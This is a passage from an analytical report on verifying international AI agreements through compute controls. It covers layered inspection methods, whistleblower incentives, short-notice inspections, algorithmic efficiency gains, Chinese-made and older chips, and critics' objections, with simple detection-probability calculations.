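None of these controls would stop every evader. An offline chip does not respond to a location check, satellites miss small sites, and inspectors cannot visit every building that might contain 16 chips. Several researchers therefore recommend combining controls, so that someone who gets past one still has to get past the others. Most of the controls also weaken each year as AI and chips improve, and combining them slows this decline but does not stop it.

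### Six layers

Baker and colleagues make the most detailed case for layers in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They consider an agreement covering work that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months. Inspectors would have four tasks:

1. confirm that declared work happened as declared;
2. confirm that the declared work follows the rules;
3. confirm that known data centres do no undeclared work;
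4. confirm that nobody has hidden data centres.

A layer is a set of similar methods that covers all four tasks.

| Layer | Relies on | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip security features | Chips | Chips run only approved system software and keep records of their work | Inspectors may not trust the maker; owners may have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | Outside devices | Devices intercept the data chips exchange and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips |
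| Analog sensors | Outside sensors | Sensors measure power and similar quantities, and trusted computers repeat samples of the work | Sizeable margin of error; possibly one sensor per chip |
| Whistleblower programmes | People | Staff report violations in confidence | A few loyal accomplices may stay silent |
| Interviews | People | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Accomplices may lie well |
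| National intelligence | Mostly people | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues think each layer could eventually verify compliance on its own. Governments could start using the last three soon, but evaders can probably get around the first three until engineers make substantial progress. The sensor experiments described earlier also justify caution, because most used single chips or simulated sites.

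Controls can also interfere with each other. A network tap is useful only if the traffic is unencrypted or the inspector has the key, but some designs for fixed sets of chips would encrypt that traffic.

Adding layers of control helps little if they all cover the same task. Suppose inspectors catch 97% of violations in known data centres but only 30% of those in hidden ones. A sensible evader would build a hidden data centre, so the agreement's effective detection rate is 30%. Yet Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that they focused mostly on monitoring known sites.

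### When one failure defeats several checks

If three independent checks each miss 30% of violations, the share that all three miss is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027

or 2.7%. But suppose that in a share c of cases, one stolen key or one corrupt official defeats all three checks at once. The share missed is then

M = c + (1 − c) × m³

where m is the share of the remaining cases that each check misses. If c is 10% and each check still misses 30% of all violations, m is about 22% and M is about 11%. That is four times the figure for independent checks, and no number of further checks with the same weakness could bring it below 10%.

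Location checks, attestation and reports of licence use all rely on the chip's device key, so someone who extracts the key can defeat all three. A state can also deliberately weaken whistleblowing, interviews and foreign espionage together by choosing a small, carefully vetted team. The six layers may therefore offer less protection against a state than six independent layers would.

Baker and colleagues point out that layers can also strengthen one another. Someone who wants to tamper with thousands of chips needs engineers to find a flaw and technicians to exploit it, and any of them could reveal the plan.

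False alarms add up too. If each of three independent checks wrongly flags 3% of lawful sites, and inspectors respond to any alarm, they will investigate about 9% of lawful sites. Requiring two checks to agree would cut that to 0.3%, but detection would fall from 97% to 78%.

### Rahman's ratings

Rahman rated six countermeasures against a developer who spreads a training run over many unregistered sites.

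| Countermeasure | Against non-state evaders | Against states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Memory limit for unregistered sites | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Limits on internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

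None of the six rates higher than medium against a state, though the ratings are one researcher's judgement, not measurements. Traffic monitoring rates lowest because each site in a training run of more than 10^25 FLOP needs less than 40 megabits per second, while the average American household connection can upload at 57. Encryption hides what the sites send, and their operators can vary the pattern of traffic without slowing the training.

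Registries are rated highly on the assumption that they cover most chips, which would take years to achieve. Whistleblower programmes could start with existing hardware.

### People who might talk

Baker and colleagues report that GPT-4 had 287 credited contributors, Llama 3 had 529 and Gemini had 1,254. These credits probably leave out many others who might notice a violation, such as data-centre builders and suppliers' staff. The formula for the chance of finding at least one hidden site also gives the chance of at least one report. If each person independently had only a 1% chance of reporting a violation, a group as large as GPT-4's would have a 94% chance of producing at least one report.

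Rahman argues that distributed training is especially exposed to informants because every site needs staff. If three people worked at each of the 34 sites in the simulated run described earlier, there would be 102 potential informants and a 64% chance of a report. Koopmanschap and Barten make the opposite point, that smaller sites employ fewer people and leave fewer traces. Both are right, because a large network can have many potential informants even if each site has few. But breaking the treaty draft's ban takes only two sites, and with six people involved, the chance of a report is 6%.

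The formula probably overstates how well whistleblowing works, because colleagues influence one another and a technician who installs servers may not know what they are for. Baker and colleagues propose giving staff more information and a safer way to report. Employers would regularly send relevant staff to a building secured by the inspectors, where the staff could check the company's declarations against what they knew. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so the employer could not tell from its length who had reported something. To protect trade secrets, staff could pass on only a small amount of information.

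Paying whistleblowers might also help. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives them 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their reports, and it awarded about $600 million in 2023. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would create a similar programme at BIS for export violations, with anonymous reporting. Members of both chambers of Congress introduced it in 2025, and Rahman reported in May 2026 that the Senate had passed it. It still needs House approval and the president's signature. The Act deals with diverted chips, so Rahman suggests a parallel programme for unauthorised training runs.

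People working on a foreign government's secret project would be much harder for such a programme to reach, which is why its rating against states is low. The programme could also become less useful if AI systems take over more of the engineering, because fewer people would know about a violation.

### Inspections at short notice

Nuclear arms control offers a precedent for surprise visits. The New START treaty let the United States and Russia each make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year of the other's nuclear facilities, but the inspections stopped in 2020. Rahman cites this precedent but describes it as 18 inspections a year from 2011 to 2022. The inspections show that rivals can accept intrusive visits, but also that the visits can end while the treaty is still in force.

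Eighteen visits a year may be enough when each side has declared a short list of bases, but they would be almost useless for searching the roughly 235,000 American sites that could mask the power use of 16 H100s. AI inspectors would need a tip, a missing chip or a suspicious electricity bill to know where to look, so inspections depend heavily on the other layers.

Finding one site could expose the rest of a network. But some training methods keep working when a site drops out, so Rahman recommends that inspectors visit all the suspected sites at the same time.

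### Less computing for the same ability

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Rahman uses an estimate that the amount needed falls threefold each year. If a model takes C₀ FLOP today, an equally capable one will take

C = C₀ / 3^t

after t years. Barnett cites estimates of the yearly gain that range from threefold to 60-fold, so the time a fixed limit remains useful is very uncertain. The table shows how long it would take before 10^24 FLOP, the treaty draft's ban, was enough to train a model that takes 10^26 today.

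| Yearly gain | Time until 10^24 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (Rahman's assumption under a treaty) | 11.4 years |
| Threefold | 4.2 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years |

Efficiency gains also make hidden training much cheaper and harder to detect. If the compute needed to train a given model falls threefold each year, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take about 1.1 × 10^24 in two years. In Rahman's simulation, that would reduce the operation from 34 unregistered sites costing $31 million to two sites costing $1.6 million. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one site, inspectors would have to visit about 180,000 buildings, up from 20,000.

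A regulator could respond by lowering the limit to a third of its previous value each year. The treaty draft's ban would then fall from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP in a little over four years and apply to many more companies and universities. A law aimed only at the most advanced models would need to raise its threshold instead, so no single number can both keep a dangerous ability out of reach and apply only to the frontier. Ansari notes that the computing used for frontier training has doubled about every six months, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models, and cites a proposal to raise the European threshold to 10^26 FLOP.

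Some gains do not appear in a count of training FLOP. A developer can train a large model, keep it private and use its outputs to teach a smaller one that stays below the threshold. Fine-tuning typically needs less than 1% of the computing used in the original training. Developers can also let a finished model work on each question for longer.

Banning research into more efficient training would slow the decline. Barnett thinks governments could track and interview the researchers involved, because few people can now meaningfully advance the frontier. This would be far less effective if AI systems did the research. Baker and colleagues doubt that anyone could enforce a fixed limit on computing indefinitely. They see verification mainly as a way to give governments time to understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread.

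### Chips made in China

American rules on chip features do not apply to chips that Chinese companies design and make themselves. According to the figures Rahman uses, Huawei's Ascend 910C has about 60% of an H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic and costs $26,000, compared with $25,000 for the H100. A Chinese developer therefore pays about 1.7 times as much for the same speed as an H100 would provide, roughly the premium for smuggled Nvidia servers.

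Chinese-made chips were still a small part of the world's supply at the end of 2025. Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million H100-equivalents to China, out of 20.2 million worldwide. China's figure includes legal imports, so Chinese-made chips in China must have been less than 6% of the world total.

Beijing seems willing to accept a shortage while its own industry grows. The roughly 600,000 H200s held up in Hong Kong would have increased that 1.12 million by more than half. If Huawei can eventually fill the gap, export controls will lose much of their force, and so will any American offer to sell licensed chips.

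A treaty that included China could cover its factories. Barnett thinks new chips are much easier to track than those already sold, because only a few plants make them, and new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. Barnett recommends restricting exports of chipmaking equipment to countries unlikely to accept inspections. Koopmanschap and Barten do not think anyone could secretly build a plant for frontier AI chips today. That could change as violations require less computing power, but they expect hidden data centres to become a problem first, because even a small chip factory is easier to find than a data centre.

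### Chips already in use

Every AI chip sold without location checks or a licence stays outside those controls unless its owner installs suitable firmware. Rahman points out that distributed training can now use different kinds of chips in one run, so an evader could combine new chips with unregistered older ones to push a run above a threshold without the regulator noticing.

Older chips can be a reasonable choice. At Rahman's prices, A100s cost about $22,000 per H100-equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, slightly less than a new H100. They use more electricity for the same work and cannot use the faster 8-bit arithmetic, but they have more memory relative to their speed, which helps at small sites.

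Older chips will make up a smaller share of the world's computing power as companies install newer ones. But whether a ban works depends on the absolute number of chips that inspectors cannot account for, as Barnett stresses. If inspectors missed one in 10,000 of the H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's count, they would miss about 2,000. Running together at half their peak speed, those chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days.

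### The closing window

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett asks whether governments that do not want to restrain AI today could still do so later. The paper sorts 15 developments that might prevent this into four groups: governments could lose track of the hardware, training limits could stop working, someone could build a catastrophically dangerous model, or politics could make an agreement impossible.

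Barnett considers four of the 15 reversible, including states' refusal to accept inspections and the political influence of AI companies. Six, such as the spread of untracked chips, would be difficult to reverse. The other five, such as the discovery of more efficient training methods, would be almost impossible to undo.

The argument relies on the difference between training a model and running it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it may take only a few. The largest freely downloadable models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Once a dangerous model exists, its developer cannot prove to a rival that every copy is gone. Governments would then have to monitor even small groups of chips, because running the model doesn't require the large data centres that make training visible.

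Barnett sees no reliable sign by which governments could recognize that it was too late, and therefore recommends that they act early. The recommended steps are to locate existing chips, require location checks on new ones, encourage small buyers to rent chips instead of owning them, fund monitoring technology, require developers to report their models' abilities, and begin talks between the United States and China.

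This is a good argument for cheap measures that would be useful anyway, such as counting chips. It is less convincing for expensive ones, because Barnett does not estimate how likely each development is or when it might happen. The advice to act early would be the same whether the window closes in two years or twenty.

Development times strengthen the case for urgency. Ansari cites an estimate that adds up to between five and a half and eight years before enough chips carry new on-chip mechanisms. If the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would then take between 2.4 × 10^23 and 1.5 × 10^22. Both figures are below the threshold for the treaty draft's ban, so the ban would no longer cover models as capable as today's largest by the time the chips could enforce it.

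### The sceptics

Some critics doubt that it ever made sense to control computing power. In *It's Just Distributed Computing: Rethinking AI Governance*, Mueller (2024) argues that AI is simply a range of applications built on the same devices, networks, data and software as the rest of computing. Mueller concludes that governing AI as a whole "means total control of distributed computing", and would prefer rules for particular uses.

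Mueller's argument doesn't fit today's frontier very well, because high-end AI chips are a tiny fraction of all chips and the largest training runs use buildings that analysts can find in satellite images. The argument becomes more persuasive as the computing power needed falls. Barnett agrees that controlling hardware would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Rules for particular uses are also limited, because a government can apply them only to uses it knows about.

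The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) raises a second objection, arguing that rival governments would not trust one another enough to stop AI development or open their technology to inspection. Each would have a strong incentive to cheat, and even if the others could reliably detect cheating, they could not force a powerful state to comply.

Better sensors cannot overcome that objection. Baker and colleagues list sanctions, export controls, cyberattacks and military attacks among the possible responses to a violation, but most of these would be dangerous against a nuclear power. Barnett replies that leaders frightened enough to restrain their own AI development would probably be frightened enough to enforce an agreement. That may be true, but enforcement would then depend on a level of alarm that governments do not yet feel.

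Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) is more moderate. It warns that "any single point of control will be circumvented", because of smuggling and more efficient algorithms, and recommends combining training thresholds, checks on cloud customers and limits on the use of finished models. Its main example is DeepSeek, which built a competitive model despite the export controls. But DeepSeek's chief executive said the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, so the example also shows the controls had an effect.

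Most supporters of hardware controls would accept that determined evaders will sometimes succeed. Ansari argues that a control is worthwhile if evasion costs companies and non-state groups more than compliance, and if a state that cheats leaves evidence. Delay can also be valuable. Suppose controls leave a developer with a tenth of a rival's computing power. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the developer can match the rival's current model in about 2.1 years. If it improves 60-fold a year, the delay is less than seven months, which would leave very little time to prepare defences.
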